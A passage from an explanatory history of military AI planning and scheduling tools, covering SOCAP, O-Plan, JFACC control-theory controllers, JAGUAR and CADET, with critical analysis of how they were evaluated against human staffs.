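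Bienkowski had the impression that officers would accept an automatic planner if it explained its decisions in military terms and let them override it. SRI decided to add explanations next, rather than more knowledge about air campaigns. This was sensible, but it rested on the opinions of two people at a demonstration. Before the experiment, SRI had also listed the quality of the plans, compared with those of human planners, as a criterion, but watching a demonstration could not establish how they compared.

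Officers adopted the Air Campaign Planning Tool, which left the planning to them. According to Fikes and Garvey, officers used it in major exercises in Korea and Europe and to plan missions over the no-fly zones after the Gulf War.

### O-Plan's lost hours

Edinburgh's contribution to the initiative was O-Plan, another planner that worked from stored rules. In their first year, its developers repeated a cut-down version of SOCAP's scenario. The harder of two tasks was to deter three enemy forces that had crossed a border and counter nine more that threatened to.

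O-Plan could generate plans for both tasks, but at first the search took hours. Many of the available units were so similar that it made little difference which one went, yet the program still explored the combinations. Drabble, Tate and Dalton report in *O-Plan Project Evaluation Experiments and Results* that they wrote a function that chose O-Plan's next decision, in particular so that it selected a unit before planning how to move it. This cut the search time from hours to seconds.

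A little advice from someone who understood the problem helped more than a great deal of computing, which gave people a reason to stay involved apart from trust or responsibility. The example somewhat overstates the value of human help, because the advice came from a developer who knew how the planner worked, and a staff officer might not have known what to tell it.

Later versions of O-Plan could also repair a plan during an operation. In one example, a truck's engine fails during an evacuation on Pacifica. If there is time, O-Plan sends a tow truck and leaves the passengers aboard. If not, it moves them to a helicopter or another truck. For a burst tyre, it only delays the truck while the driver changes the wheel. Drabble and colleagues also linked O-Plan to an analysis tool called EXPECT. Its table compared several COAs on features such as the number of ports, the number of logistics personnel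 and the date on which the last forces would arrive, and the officer then chose between them.

### Steering a plan

Large plans are hard to supervise as well as to write. Oates and Cohen (1994) write in *Toward a Plan Steering Agent* that when a plan has hundreds or thousands of events, it may be impossible to tell whether they are unfolding as intended. A few late ships may not matter, or they may be the start of a jam that will close a port for a week.

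Researchers proposed a program that would monitor a plan as it was carried out, predict situations in which goals would fail or take too long, and change the plan before those situations arose. For example, if too many ships were heading for one port, the program might divert some of them. It would not need to build plans from scratch or understand why the cargo mattered.

Oates and Cohen tested their agent on a simulated transport network that was already running to a schedule. The agent had limited knowledge of transport and followed simple rules of thumb, but they found that it significantly improved throughput, the amount the network moved in a given time. The group then compared how well a person, the agent, and both together kept the network running. The person and the agent together did better than either alone.

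SOCAP and O-Plan had no such comparison, so this is the initiative's most direct evidence for shared work. However, the case was favourable, because throughput is easy to measure and everyone agrees that more is better. The simulation had no enemy, and no commander who might prefer to let the cargo wait. The goal was also fixed in advance. When the same group later built a joint planner for analysing data, it struggled to keep the person and the program working towards the same goal and informed of each other's progress.

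### How mixed-initiative planning became an aim

TEMPLAR had already used a simple form of mixed-initiative planning. During the 1990s the idea grew into a research programme of its own. AAAI (1996), the main American association for AI research, published a volume of the initiative's papers, five of which had "mixed-initiative" in the title.

This shift happened for two reasons. The builders of SOCAP and O-Plan had found that realistic problems were too complex to automate fully. Fikes and Garvey add that even if a machine could produce a whole plan, people might not trust it unless they had seen it take shape and contributed to it. The usual proposal was for the computer to search extensively through alternatives and for people to make the broader decisions.

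Researchers disagreed about how to divide the work between people and programs. Tate, in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan*, treated planning as a process in which person and program each narrow down a set of unfinished alternative plans. An officer might rule out a port and the program might rule out a date, and the software gave neither authority over the other. At SRI, Myers (1996), in *Advisable Planning Systems*, proposed that people give a planning program general advice about the plan they wanted and how to search for it. The program would then build most of the plan. Later researchers objected that such systems left the program in control, with people as advisers.

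A group at the University of Rochester started from the conversation between user and system instead. Its TRAINS-95 system helped a person route trains on a map, and more than 100 people had tried it, many of them at conferences, by the time the group described it. Traditional planning technology played no major part in the system, and the group found it difficult to see how it could. If the group was right, a better display would not be enough to make SIPE-2 work well with a person.

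The initiative's most readily deployable products were schedulers rather than planners. Carnegie Mellon's Barrel Allocator assigned aircraft and crews to airlift missions for the Air Force's Air Mobility Command. The missions usually needed more aircraft than the command had, so a fully automatic scheduler could not satisfy every request. A human scheduler might know that one delivery could wait a day, relax its deadline, and run the program again. Users could choose how much to automate, and they learned by experimenting when to trust the program's decisions.

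The preface to the 2005 *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* set a stricter standard for the field, defining the goal as a joint system that performs better than either people or computers alone. Officers' approval is not enough to show that a system meets this standard, which requires comparing people alone, computers alone and the two together, as in the plan steering experiments.

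### JADE and the use of old plans

Military planners usually find an old plan that resembles the new problem and adapt it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, built a tool called ForMAT to support this practice. It stored deployment plans that people had made, let planners search them, and helped them analyse the purpose of each part.

*Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (1997) describes how researchers connected ForMAT to Prodigy/Analogy, a Carnegie Mellon planner that could both adapt old plans and generate new steps. To adapt a plan sensibly, a program needs a record of the reasons behind it. If the record shows that an old plan included an air defence battery because the enemy had bombers, the planner can drop the battery when the new enemy has no bombers. Without that record, the program can only copy the battery or ask the user whether to keep it.

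The combination led to JADE, the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution, which BBN developed using a fast knowledge base from the University of Maryland. It was meant to produce the same kind of deployment data that DART checked. A planner dragged a group of forces from an old plan onto the new destination on a map. JADE compared the result with its stored knowledge and the goals of the mission, and prompted the planner about anything that needed changing. It could also suggest additions.

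In 1999 JADE was still a prototype. Its developers later demonstrated it and integrated it with the Global Command and Control System, the main American network for directing joint operations. This integration made JADE available to real planners, but it is weaker evidence than DART's record in the Gulf, where a headquarters asked for the tool during a war and used it on an actual deployment.

SRI's programmers had to turn officers' knowledge into rules before SOCAP could propose anything. JADE avoided much of this work because much of the knowledge it needed was already in the old plans. It was therefore most useful for a crisis that resembled an earlier one. Any mistakes in the old plans could pass into the new plan unless the checks or the planner caught them.

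## DARPA's attempt to run air campaigns by control theory

DARPA also intended to use the planning software of the 1990s in air operations. It named the programme after the Joint Force Air Component Commander (JFACC), the officer who directs the aircraft of every service in a joint operation. The software was meant to help that officer's headquarters produce the daily air tasking order. But the armed services were already funding similar work, so in the winter of 1998 DARPA ended the effort and restarted the programme around control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots.

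McCorry and Morse (2000), in *Bringing Control Theory to C2*, wrote that the new programme was meant to "verify (or disprove)" the hypothesis that control theory could bring "quantum improvements" to selected problems in military command and control. McCorry, an Air Force colonel, managed the programme, and Morse was its chief technologist. They modelled the idea on the F-16 fighter, which a computer keeps stable because human reflexes are too slow to do so, leaving the pilot to concentrate on fighting. They wanted to relieve commanders in the same way, and compared the result to a prosthesis.

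### From a thermostat to an air campaign

A thermostat set to 20°C measures 17°C, calculates an error of three degrees, turns up the heating, and measures again a few minutes later. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat can respond without detecting the window itself, because the effect shows up in the next measurement. This is feedback control. Engineers call control without feedback open-loop control. An example is a heater on a two-hour timer, which runs for the full two hours even if the room is already hot.

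An air campaign has the same elements. Engineers call whatever they are controlling the "plant", a word that comes from chemical plants.

| Element | Heated room | Air campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | 20°C | All enemy missile sites destroyed by 1800 tomorrow |
| Plant | Room and heater | Both sides' forces, the ground and the weather |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Reports of damage and losses after each raid |
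| Error | Three degrees too cold | More sites still working than the plan allowed for |
| Correction | More heat | More aircraft on the next raid |

A battle is harder to control than the temperature of a room. Jelinek (2002), in *Model Predictive Risk Control of Military Operations*, a paper from Honeywell's part of the programme, pointed out that an enemy, unlike nature, cares about the outcome. Smokescreens and deceit also corrupt the measurements. Nobody can run a battle in advance to learn how it responds, whereas a heating engineer can test a room for a week.

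Feedback can also do harm. If damage reports arrive a day late, a controller may keep sending aircraft against a target that earlier raids have destroyed, and then cut back too far when the reports come in. McCorry and Morse called this overshooting "hunting", and assigned one team to look for it and similar faults.

### Controllers against simulated wars

The teams tested their controllers in a simulated war. According to *Our Application*, a lecture slide from one of the simulation teams, 14 groups built controllers and two built competing simulations. A controller could only send orders to the simulation and receive reports from it, so it could not look up the true position of an enemy missile. Teams had to show how well their methods could work and also find where those methods failed, for instance by removing reports or changing the enemy's behaviour.

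In Jelinek's main example of such a controller, a commander receives an order at 0600 to destroy 11 real surface-to-air missile sites and one decoy by 1800 the next day, with a 95% chance of success. Each raid takes six hours, so there is time for six. The controller looks for the smallest force that gives a 95% chance of success over all the remaining raids, assuming the enemy plays its best strategy.

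1. Before the first raid the controller recommends seven aircraft. It forecasts that five aircraft and four missile sites will most likely survive.
2. After the raid, damage reports replace the forecast.
3. The controller repeats the calculation from the new position. In one simulated battle the first two raids went better than expected, and it withdrew three aircraft and then another. In a second battle the first raid went badly, and it called for two more.

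The controlled force won 99 of 100 simulated battles. Jelinek then set the missiles' lethality in the controller's model to half its actual value, and the force still won 93. He calculated that without the controller, the same error would have caused the force to lose about 17 battles in 100. The controller only had to respond to the loss of aircraft, without detecting that its model understated the missiles' lethality.

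However, one wrong number is a mild test of the controller. The enemy in this example always fights with every remaining site. A real enemy might switch off half its radars and wait. If the damage reports then counted the silent sites as destroyed, the controller could stop too early.

ALPHATECH, a company in Massachusetts, worked on assigning aircraft to missions across a whole air operation. This is difficult because so many situations can arise. Curry and Castanon (2001), in *New World Vistas*, described a simplified model the company had developed for the Air Force, and much of this work fed into the JFACC programme. In the model, V locations and M aircraft give 2^V × (V + 1)^M possible states, since each location is either visited or unvisited, and each aircraft is either at one of the locations or destroyed. Twenty locations and five aircraft give about four trillion states.

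ALPHATECH used a method called rollout because no computer of the time could work out the best response to every state in advance. Rollout chooses each move once the current state is known. It simulates what would follow each possible move if all later decisions followed a simple rule of thumb, then picks the move with the best average result.

In *Closed-loop control for joint air operations*, Wohletz, Castañon and Curry (2001) found that rollout did significantly better in a small simulated operation than an "open-loop feedback" strategy based on the same rule of thumb. The open-loop feedback strategy replans in response to new reports, but it calculates each plan as if no more information will arrive. Rollout allows for later changes of plan, so it can keep aircraft where they will be useful if a new target appears.

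McCorry and Morse reported other early results halfway through an 18-month phase. One team, which modelled forces as insects following scent trails, found that the expected outcome improved steeply once Blue's suppression of enemy air defences passed 30%, but only modestly after that. In another team's simulated battle between equal forces, Blue lost with a standard game-theory strategy but won when it chose its moves to influence Red's. A third team cut the data passing between levels of command by a factor of 10 to 100.

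These results show that the methods worked on problems the teams had largely set themselves. At this stage DARPA let the teams specify how their simulated wars behaved, and McCorry and Morse conceded that many of the models were crude. The 30% threshold is a property of the insect model, and no air commander could have relied on it. The teams also compared their controllers with other algorithms rather than with a human staff, so the experiments did not show whether a controller could run a campaign better than people do.

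Many controllers needed a number to maximise, typically the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. This created a problem that better simulations would not have solved. McCorry and Morse asked who would assign these values, and how to convert a commander's intent into numbers. One team let the commander rank outcomes instead of assigning them values. Jelinek asked the commander for a deadline, a chance of success and an acceptable loss, arguing that a field commander cannot reasonably say how many bombers an airbase is worth. Both methods make the commander's job easier but still require someone to say what matters.

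### INSPECT and the case for people

*The DARPA JFACC program* (Heise and Morse, 2000) describes several uses the programme considered for its controllers, from forecasting to "fully autonomous operation". At the programme's first symposium, Valente, Blythe and colleagues (1999) from the University of Southern California argued against full autonomy in *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*. They drew on their experience with INSPECT, a program that identified problems in air campaign plans written by people. They had built it with Checkmate, the Pentagon group whose Colonel Plebanek had been uneasy about SOCAP's "black box", and connected it to the Air Campaign Planning Tool.

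A plan in that tool was a hierarchy of objectives, each serving the one above it. Planners typed the objectives as ordinary sentences, which INSPECT could not interpret. But the sentences used fewer than 30 verbs, and each verb took only certain kinds of object, so the team wrote a grammar for the objectives and an editor that offered valid ways to complete a sentence. INSPECT could then extract an action, a target and a deadline from "destroy petroleum distribution facilities before the 15th day".

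Suppose a plan included the objective of attaining air superiority, with suppressing enemy sorties below it and destroying support facilities at enemy airbases below that. If someone deleted the middle objective while revising the plan, INSPECT, which checked that every objective had a parent, would add the airbase strikes to a list of problems. It graded each problem as a warning, a caution or a note, a convention familiar to pilots, then explained it and suggested a fix. In this case, the planner could link the strikes directly to air superiority. INSPECT also checked for contradictory timings, missions that no available aircraft could fly, and plans that omitted something basic, such as protecting one's own forces.

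INSPECT found unintentional errors in every plan that the team's experts produced. This is good evidence that a machine can usefully criticise plans, although Valente and colleagues gave no figures for how many of the errors were serious. It is weaker evidence for their main conclusion, that full automation is often impracticable in large real-world problems, because INSPECT checked plans rather than writing them, and the errors, if anything, are a reason to doubt the human planners.

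### Which reasons have lasted?

Two of the team's reasons for keeping people active concerned the technology of the time. Programmers could not encode all the knowledge that real campaigns required, and a program could not detect when its knowledge had gone out of date. Valente and colleagues wrote that machines could not do the latter "at the moment".

They had also begun to reduce the problem with PSMTool, which let officers add checks to a program that looked for flaws in Army plans, although somebody still had to notice that a check was missing. Four officers with a day's training added more checks, worked faster and made fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. A fifth, who had no programming experience, managed to use it after a 45-minute demonstration.

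Language models have since weakened the first reason, because they have broad knowledge that nobody had to write out as rules. But people may still need to prepare the problem for them, as developers did for a successful tool in a recent Air Force trial, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Valente and colleagues also argued that people fear giving up important decisions, particularly when lives are at stake, if they cannot see why a machine made its choice or what the alternatives were. This is an objection to unexplained automation, and better explanations would largely answer it. The risk to life does not settle who should decide, because it would be a reason to use a controller if the controller reliably lost fewer aircrew than a human staff.

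The task-related reason is that the standards for a good plan change with the situation, the commander's preferences and the institution's practices. Battlefield sensors cannot measure the losses a government is currently willing to accept. McCorry and Morse had encountered the same difficulty when they asked where a controller's values would come from.

But this reason supports a smaller role for people than Valente and colleagues wanted. People would need to set and revise the goals, but not work out every correction. In Jelinek's example, a commander could specify the 95% chance and the acceptable loss, and let the controller decide the size of the raids for the next 36 hours. People would have to step in again when goals conflicted, for instance when there were too few aircraft to give every task its required chance of success. Jelinek's system could negotiate even these conflicts automatically,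 but it could drop a task only with the permission of whoever had set it.

### JAGUAR and the 800 staff

In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, DARPA invited proposals for JAGUAR, a programme to automate much of the work of an air operations centre. DARPA's *Joint Air/Ground Operations* (2003) noted that such a centre could have 800 staff. It credited the roughly 2,000 sorties a day over Iraq almost entirely to the skills of such staff rather than to their software. DARPA wanted to cut the staff needed for battle management about tenfold, which would leave a centre of that size with about 80 people.

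The need for more speed was less obvious. Nextgov's *Air Force awards JAGUAR contracts* (2003) reported that coordinating an air attack took about four days by the end of the 1991 Gulf War and 45 minutes in 2003. But DARPA expected more unmanned aircraft and more complicated missions, and feared that without better automation the staffs would become too large to train, deploy and supply.

JAGUAR's design was a feedback loop. One program would generate plans, a second would monitor them, and a third would update the system's models of aircraft and tactics. The third program took on a task the JFACC teams had postponed, which was to match a controller's model to a world its designers had not specified. Five companies received contracts worth up to $36.5 million in total. ALPHATECH was to build the plan generator, Lockheed Martin the monitor, and BBN the model updater. Draper Laboratory would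 design the overall system, and Northrop Grumman would design the experiments.

Lockheed Martin (2003) said its monitoring software would follow each mission, detect departures from the plan, estimate their effects and alert an operator, who would replan the mission or redirect aircraft. If a tanker turned back with engine trouble, for example, the software could work out which strikes had been relying on its fuel, and an officer would decide which of them to cancel. Charles River Analytics, a subcontractor, designed displays for mixed-initiative work between the operators and the automation.

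Lockheed Martin also promised that its software would reduce the staff needed to plan and replan missions by 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the company's account, in which people did the replanning. The announcement listed replanning both among the routine functions for computers and among the operators' "defining moments". To cut staff that much, ALPHATECH's generator would have had to do most of the replanning, with the remaining staff approving or changing its proposals. With 2,000 missions a day, cutting the staff from 800 to 80 would raise the load from 2.5 missions per person to 25, leaving much less time to check each one and making automation bias more likely.

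DARPA planned trials at an Air Force simulation centre in New Mexico to measure JAGUAR's errors, speed and effectiveness, and the workload it placed on operators. DARPA hoped to have a working prototype by early 2008.

Air operations centres still had large staffs after JAGUAR. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, later quoted a DARPA manager as saying that a centre could have up to "a couple of thousand people". Staff size alone is not enough to tell whether JAGUAR's software planned badly or the Air Force never adopted it. The manager was working on RSPACE, a later attempt to automate air planning and spread it across several headquarters. For that programme, DARPA wanted people to provide "insight and creativity" while machines tracked details and compared options.

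## CADET: machine-made battle plans judged against human ones

The developers of CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, compared its plans with human ones. They took battle plans that Army staffs had written during exercises, used CADET to plan the same battles, and asked officers to grade the results without telling them how the plans were made. The grades were close, and CADET had taken a small fraction of the time. The developers of SOCAP and the teams that built controllers for simulated air campaigns never made such a comparison.

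Work on CADET began in 1996 at Carnegie Group, a company in Pittsburgh, with money from a federal programme for small businesses. Its developers concentrated on wargaming because it is the slowest step in the MDMP, and left people to devise the COAs.

### From a sketch to 500 actions

Officers gave CADET a digital version of the usual COA sketch and statement. According to Kott and colleagues, this typically contained 5 to 50 units, the main terrain features, and 2 to 20 high-level tasks with limits on their timing. Some tasks could be the enemy's. For the attack on the bridge, an officer might enter that the 1st Battalion pins the defenders on the ridge, that the 2nd Battalion takes the forest track and seizes the bridge, and that the enemy reserve moves south.

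About 20 seconds later, on an ordinary laptop, CADET displayed a synchronization matrix of up to 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, expected losses, and the fuel and ammunition each unit would have left. The officer could edit the matrix or change the sketch and run the program again. Reaching a satisfactory plan usually took 5 to 30 minutes.

This was plan elaboration, since the idea of going through the forest had to come from an officer.

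Even elaboration required some interpretation of what officers meant. In *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, Ground, Kott and Budd give the example of two attacks that should start at the same time. An attack could be said to start when the unit leaves its assembly area, enters the objective, or first fires on the enemy. Officers usually cared about when the unit made contact with the enemy, not when the trucks began to move. The developers therefore gave each type of task an "anchor point", such as the first attack on a target, and CADET lined up these points.

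CADET also did calculations that officers tended to skip. Officers who wanted drones to watch a target continuously generally forgot the time needed to refuel and service each drone between flights. CADET included that time, so officers could see whether they had enough drones. Ground and colleagues list other common errors in manual plans, such as leaving units idle, relying on support that is out of range, and giving one unit two jobs at once.

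### How the plan grows

CADET worked from stored rules, like the planners of the 1990s. It differed mainly in scheduling each small part of the plan before going on to the next, so it found clashes such as SOCAP's crowded ports early. Early scheduling matters in a ground battle because a battalion's task depends on whether it arrives ten minutes before the enemy or ten minutes after.

CADET repeated the following steps until the plan was complete:

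1. It picks the task with the tightest time limits or the highest priority.
2. It applies the rule for that type of task. The rule finds candidate units, calculates a route if they have to move, and adds smaller tasks, including resupply and likely enemy reactions.
3. It narrows the period in which each affected task can start.
4. It gives the task to the first suitable unit that is free for long enough, at the earliest possible time.
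5. It deducts fuel, ammunition and losses, so that the unit begins its next task weaker.

Each round added 10 to 20 activities, about 5% of the finished plan. Kott and colleagues found that much larger and much smaller rounds both produced worse plans. A large round commits the program to decisions before it has enough information, and a very small one gives it too narrow a view.

The third step intersects time windows. Suppose the 2nd Battalion can start to seize the bridge between 1100 and 1300, and another unit can start to secure the far bank between 1400 and 1600. If the seizure must start 30 minutes to two hours before the securing, the other unit must start between 1130 and 1500. Only 1400 to 1500 satisfies both conditions. The seizure therefore cannot start before 1200, two hours before the other unit's earliest start.

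CADET chose routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path through a network with the lowest total of some quantity, which could be travel time or the unit's exposure to the enemy. Other estimates were simple arithmetic. To find how long it takes to lay a minefield by artillery, for example, CADET divided the rounds needed by the number the guns could fire per minute. With eight aiming points, 24 rounds for each, and six howitzers each firing two rounds a minute, the answer is 192 ÷ 12, or 16 minutes.

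CADET estimated losses from the ratio of the two sides' strengths, raised to the power 0.41. If the defenders' strength doubles, the attacker's losses rise by about a third (2^0.41 ≈ 1.33) and the defenders' losses fall by about a quarter. The formula came from the military historian Trevor Dupuy, but its results did not match what officers expected, so the developers adjusted it with the help of panels of serving and retired officers. This made CADET's estimates more credible to its users, though not necessarily more accurate, and gave the program a slight advantage in any test that officers would judge.

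### Troops in a crowded gap

CADET handled the enemy with the same sequence of action, reaction and counteraction that staffs use in a manual wargame. Kott and colleagues illustrate it with a forward passage of lines, in which one unit moves through the positions of another to attack the enemy beyond. Both units are vulnerable to artillery while this happens. If the passage starts at 0615, the planning goes as follows:

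1. **Action.** CADET schedules the 1st Brigade's passage through the 2nd Brigade.
2. **Reaction.** The rule for a passage of lines looks for enemy artillery within range. If it finds any, it adds enemy fire on the passing troops, starting 15 to 30 minutes before the passage, which is between 0545 and 0600.
3. **Counteraction.** The rule for enemy artillery fire looks for friendly units that can respond. It adds one task to locate the enemy guns and another to fire on them, both starting when the enemy's fire does.

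The plan now reserves guns for this purpose, and they can return fire within seconds if the enemy shoots. If no enemy artillery is in range, CADET adds neither the reaction nor the counteraction.

The chain always stopped there, so CADET did not predict how the enemy gunners would respond to the shelling. The officers the developers consulted saw little value in going further, and in tests, longer chains added detail without making the plans more useful. Each link is uncertain. If the enemy reaction has an even chance of happening, and each later step has an even chance of fitting the situation, a fourth step would matter only one time in eight.

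A more serious weakness is that CADET took the reaction its rule supplied without comparing it with others. If the American guns were so well placed that they would destroy any enemy battery as soon as it fired, a sensible enemy would keep its guns silent and do something else. The plan would then leave the American guns waiting for a threat that never came. Kott and colleagues acknowledged that a large part of the plan could be wrong in such a case, but they thought this would be rare because the experts behind the rules had already allowed for likely counteractions.

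Kott and Ownby (2015) wrote in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that CADET seemed to counter enemy actions several moves ahead, but that this was "largely an illusion". The program planned backwards from key events in the human concept, so it placed preparations early in the matrix without searching through future moves. It also could not reason about deception, which DARPA made a central concern of RAID, the programme it started in 2004.

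### Why officers saw plans that would not work

CADET could work in the mixed-initiative style of the 1990s, with an officer stopping it after every ten or so tasks to make changes. But its developers preferred to have it produce a complete plan at once and let the officer correct it. They thought that step-by-step work would use up much of the time the program was supposed to save, and would tie CADET to one display when they expected the Army to build it into larger systems. They also considered mixed-initiative planning too poorly understood to add to an already hard problem.

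Users typically went through CADET's steps only a few times, until they trusted the program, and then had it produce the whole plan. But a few good results are weak evidence that the program is reliable, and an officer who no longer watches the steps is less likely to notice when a rule does not suit the situation.

The developers also largely avoided backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end undoes earlier choices and tries others. If CADET could not meet a time limit or ran short of ammunition, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. Kott and colleagues had several reasons for this choice, even though a computer can try alternatives much faster than a person.

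Officers could often solve problems in ways that no rule covered. For example, CADET's plan might show the engineers reaching the minefield 20 minutes late. The commander may know that the battalion behind them is always late too, or may accept the risk of waiting. A backtracking program would have discarded this plan and perhaps produced a worse one that met every limit. Good plans also often lie close to the limits, because both sides are using everything they have. If the forest track cannot carry two battalions by the deadline, the fault is in the concept, which CADET had no authority to change. An officer who sees the complete plan with its faults can tell whether to fix a detail or draw a new sketch.

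The argument is persuasive for a handful of conflicts but weaker for dozens, many of which a program could remove by swapping one artillery battery for another. It also assumes that officers can navigate the matrix, which the later trial at Fort Leavenworth cast doubt on.

The developers rejected game theory, which would have accounted for the enemy more rigorously, because it generates its own strategy and CADET had to follow the commander's. They also found that many staff tasks, such as coordination between units, do not resemble moves in a board game.

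### The blind comparison

The developers interviewed officers, who disagreed about whether such a program was useful. Some regarded tactics as an art and dismissed the idea, some thought it would help beginners, and some expected simplistic plans that an enemy could predict. The developers set up an experiment in response.

The comparison used five brigade attacks from recent Army exercises, with the original sketches and the synchronization matrices that the staffs had written by hand. CADET planned the same attacks from the same concepts, with its rules unchanged. A retired Army officer, standing in for a user, then altered or deleted at most 2 to 3% of the entries in each of CADET's matrices.

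The judges might have recognised a machine's plan by its neatness and marked it down, so the developers prepared each plan in two styles. They tidied the staffs' matrices to look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's to make them look human. There were five attacks, each with a staff plan and a CADET plan, so the two styles gave 20 packages.

Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels from the Army and Marines, each received four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same attack. They gave each plan one grade for correctness and feasibility, one for completeness, and one for how it compared with plans they usually saw. A 5 meant typical quality. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ground and colleagues counted two of the attacks as wins for CADET, two as losses and one as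 a draw.

Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET was much faster "without loss of quality", but the grades do not establish that quality was maintained. Nine judges each assessed four packages, giving 36 assessments, or about 18 of each kind of plan. The standard error of the difference is then roughly 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or 0.67, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 points on either side of the observed difference of −0.2. CADET's plans might therefore have been anywhere from 1.5 points worse than the staffs' to 1.1 points better. A deficit of 1.5 points would be serious on a scale where a typical plan scores 5. The developers would have needed about 120 assessments of each kind of plan to estimate the difference to within half a point.

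This calculation is rough because it treats all assessments as independent, although each judge made four. Counting every grade separately would narrow the interval, but a judge who thinks a plan is wrong will probably also mark it down in the other two grades.

Style may have mattered more than source. Kott and colleagues report that undisguised CADET plans averaged 4.4 and undisguised staff plans 3.9, and that the four averages ranged from 3.9 to 5.0. The other two averages follow approximately from the overall results:

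| Source of plan | Human style | Machine style |
|---|---|---|
| Army staff | 3.9 | About 5.0 |
| CADET | About 4.0 | 4.4 |

CADET's lead in the undisguised comparison therefore seems to come from the tidiness of its plans. When both kinds of plan looked machine-made, the staffs' plans scored about 0.6 points higher. With only about nine assessments in each cell, any of these gaps could be due to chance, but the judges showed no sign of disliking plans that looked computerised. Some disliked CADET's very detailed matrices, though, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time on them.

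The test has other limits. In a few cases the original COA statement was missing, and the developers reconstructed it partly from the staff's finished matrix, so CADET may have received some of the staff's solution. Nobody ran the plans in a simulation, so the judges could assess only how sound they looked on paper. Officers who credited CADET with foresight it did not have might also have missed faults in the plans.

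Even so, the comparison is better evidence of feasibility than anything from SOCAP or the air campaign controllers. The nine judges were experienced senior officers who did not know the source of the plans, and they would probably have noticed if CADET's were absurd. The human plans came from real staffs working under exercise conditions.

### Was it 40 times faster?

CADET ran for less than two minutes per plan, and the retired officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing, or about 0.4 person-hours in total. The developers had no record of how long the staffs worked, but people familiar with similar exercises estimated that four or five officers would have taken three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours.

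The ratio is 40, although Kott and colleagues described it as "almost two orders of magnitude", which suggests something nearer 100. Using the low and high estimates for the staffs, it ranges from 30 to 50. The gain in elapsed time is smaller, because the officers on a staff work at the same time. Planning took about 22 minutes instead of three to four hours, or between an eighth and an eleventh of the time.

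These figures leave out the work of entering the sketch and statement into CADET. The developers argued that a modern headquarters would receive both in digital form, which is reasonable if officers draw the original sketch on a computer. If they draw it on acetate and one of them spends an hour copying it into CADET, the labour saving falls from a factor of 40 to about 11, which would still matter a great deal to a staff as short of time as the invented brigade's.

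### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

The blind comparison tested CADET's output after one person had tidied it up. An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tested whether a group of officers could plan with CADET. For this trial, in fiscal year 2000, the laboratory linked CADET to several other prototypes to form the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES). Officers drew their course of action with a tool from Northwestern University that recorded what each symbol meant, and built the written statement with another tool. A third program merged the drawing and the statement and passed them to CADET.

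Rasch and colleagues describe a three-day trial with eight majors and lieutenant colonels with between 11 and 23 years of service. (Kott and colleagues later wrote of two teams of eight, but there were eight officers in all.) On the first day the officers had four hours of training, much of it on how to move files between the programs and avoid crashes. They then split into two groups of four with similar skills. On the second day one group planned a brigade operation by hand and the other used ICCES. On the third day the groups swapped methods and worked on a similar scenario. Both days, each group had to produce three COAs and a synchronization matrix for the best one.

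The officers learned the system quickly and changed only 10 to 15% of the entries in CADET's matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the great majority of the plan. Both methods also produced similar estimates of losses and of how long the mission would take.

However, the officers had difficulty understanding the matrix, although they knew its format. Rasch and colleagues suggested that a synchronization matrix works as shorthand for people who have just done the thinking themselves, but much less well as an explanation of someone else's thinking. CADET's matrices were also unusually large. The small number of edits is therefore hard to interpret, since people rarely correct an entry they do not understand. The retired officer in the blind comparison had made even fewer changes, but was only one person, working alone on a plan that nobody would execute.

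The difficulty also suggests that a manual wargame helps officers understand the plan as well as fill in a table. Four officers who argue for three hours about the enemy reserve learn why the 3rd Battalion goes last. Ground and colleagues quote an Army manual that values detailed wargaming partly because it builds a common understanding of the plan. A staff that receives its matrix in 20 seconds must build that understanding another way, and the time this takes should be subtracted from the time saved. Based on the trial, Rasch and colleagues recommended animation so that officers could watch the plan unfold on a map.

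Rasch and colleagues wrote that ICCES could have shortened wargaming by several hours, but they published no measured times. Almost all of that saving would have come after the officers had entered their course of action. Drawing it on the computer might take as long as drawing it by hand.

The trial was too small for statistical analysis, and Rasch and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Each method had only two runs, and the personalities in the groups differed. Swapping the methods between groups also complicated the comparison, because by the third day both groups had practised working together and the second group to use ICCES had been trained two days earlier.

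### Did creativity suffer?

Rasch and colleagues also wanted to know whether decision aids would make officers plan by the book. They found no evidence that ICCES led to less imaginative plans, and explained that the officers had drawn their COAs freehand, with complete freedom of tactical action.

That explanation undermines the finding. The trial deliberately left out inventing a COA, which Rasch and colleagues called "highly creative". People supplied the concept under both methods, so the plans should be similarly creative. At most, the trial suggests that drawing a concept on a computer does not make it less creative, and the evidence for this comes from only four planning sessions.

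They added that ICCES might make staffs more creative, because officers could explore a wider range of COAs, including unconventional ones. This is plausible, since a commander who can see the details of a risky idea in 20 seconds has less reason to reject it untested. But the trial could not show whether faster planning would lead officers to consider more COAs, because they had to produce three and work out one of them whichever method they used.

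### Can an enemy predict the plan?

The blind comparison also did not address officers' fear that plans would be predictable, although Kott and colleagues presented it as a response to that fear. The judges graded correctness, completeness and quality. They were not asked to predict what a plan would contain, and a correct, complete plan can still be predictable.

The worry is reasonable, because CADET had one procedure for each type of task, with its rules in a fixed order, so two similar situations would lead to similar details. *Improved Hybrid Opponent System for Professional Military Training*, which concerns computer opponents in training games, rejects this kind of planning because it would usually give a single solution, "largely predictable between sessions".

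An enemy could exploit such regularity. Ground and colleagues mention that American forces have sometimes fired artillery to draw return fire that would reveal the enemy's guns. An enemy who knew that CADET always prepared a reply to artillery fire could set the same trap by firing one expendable gun.

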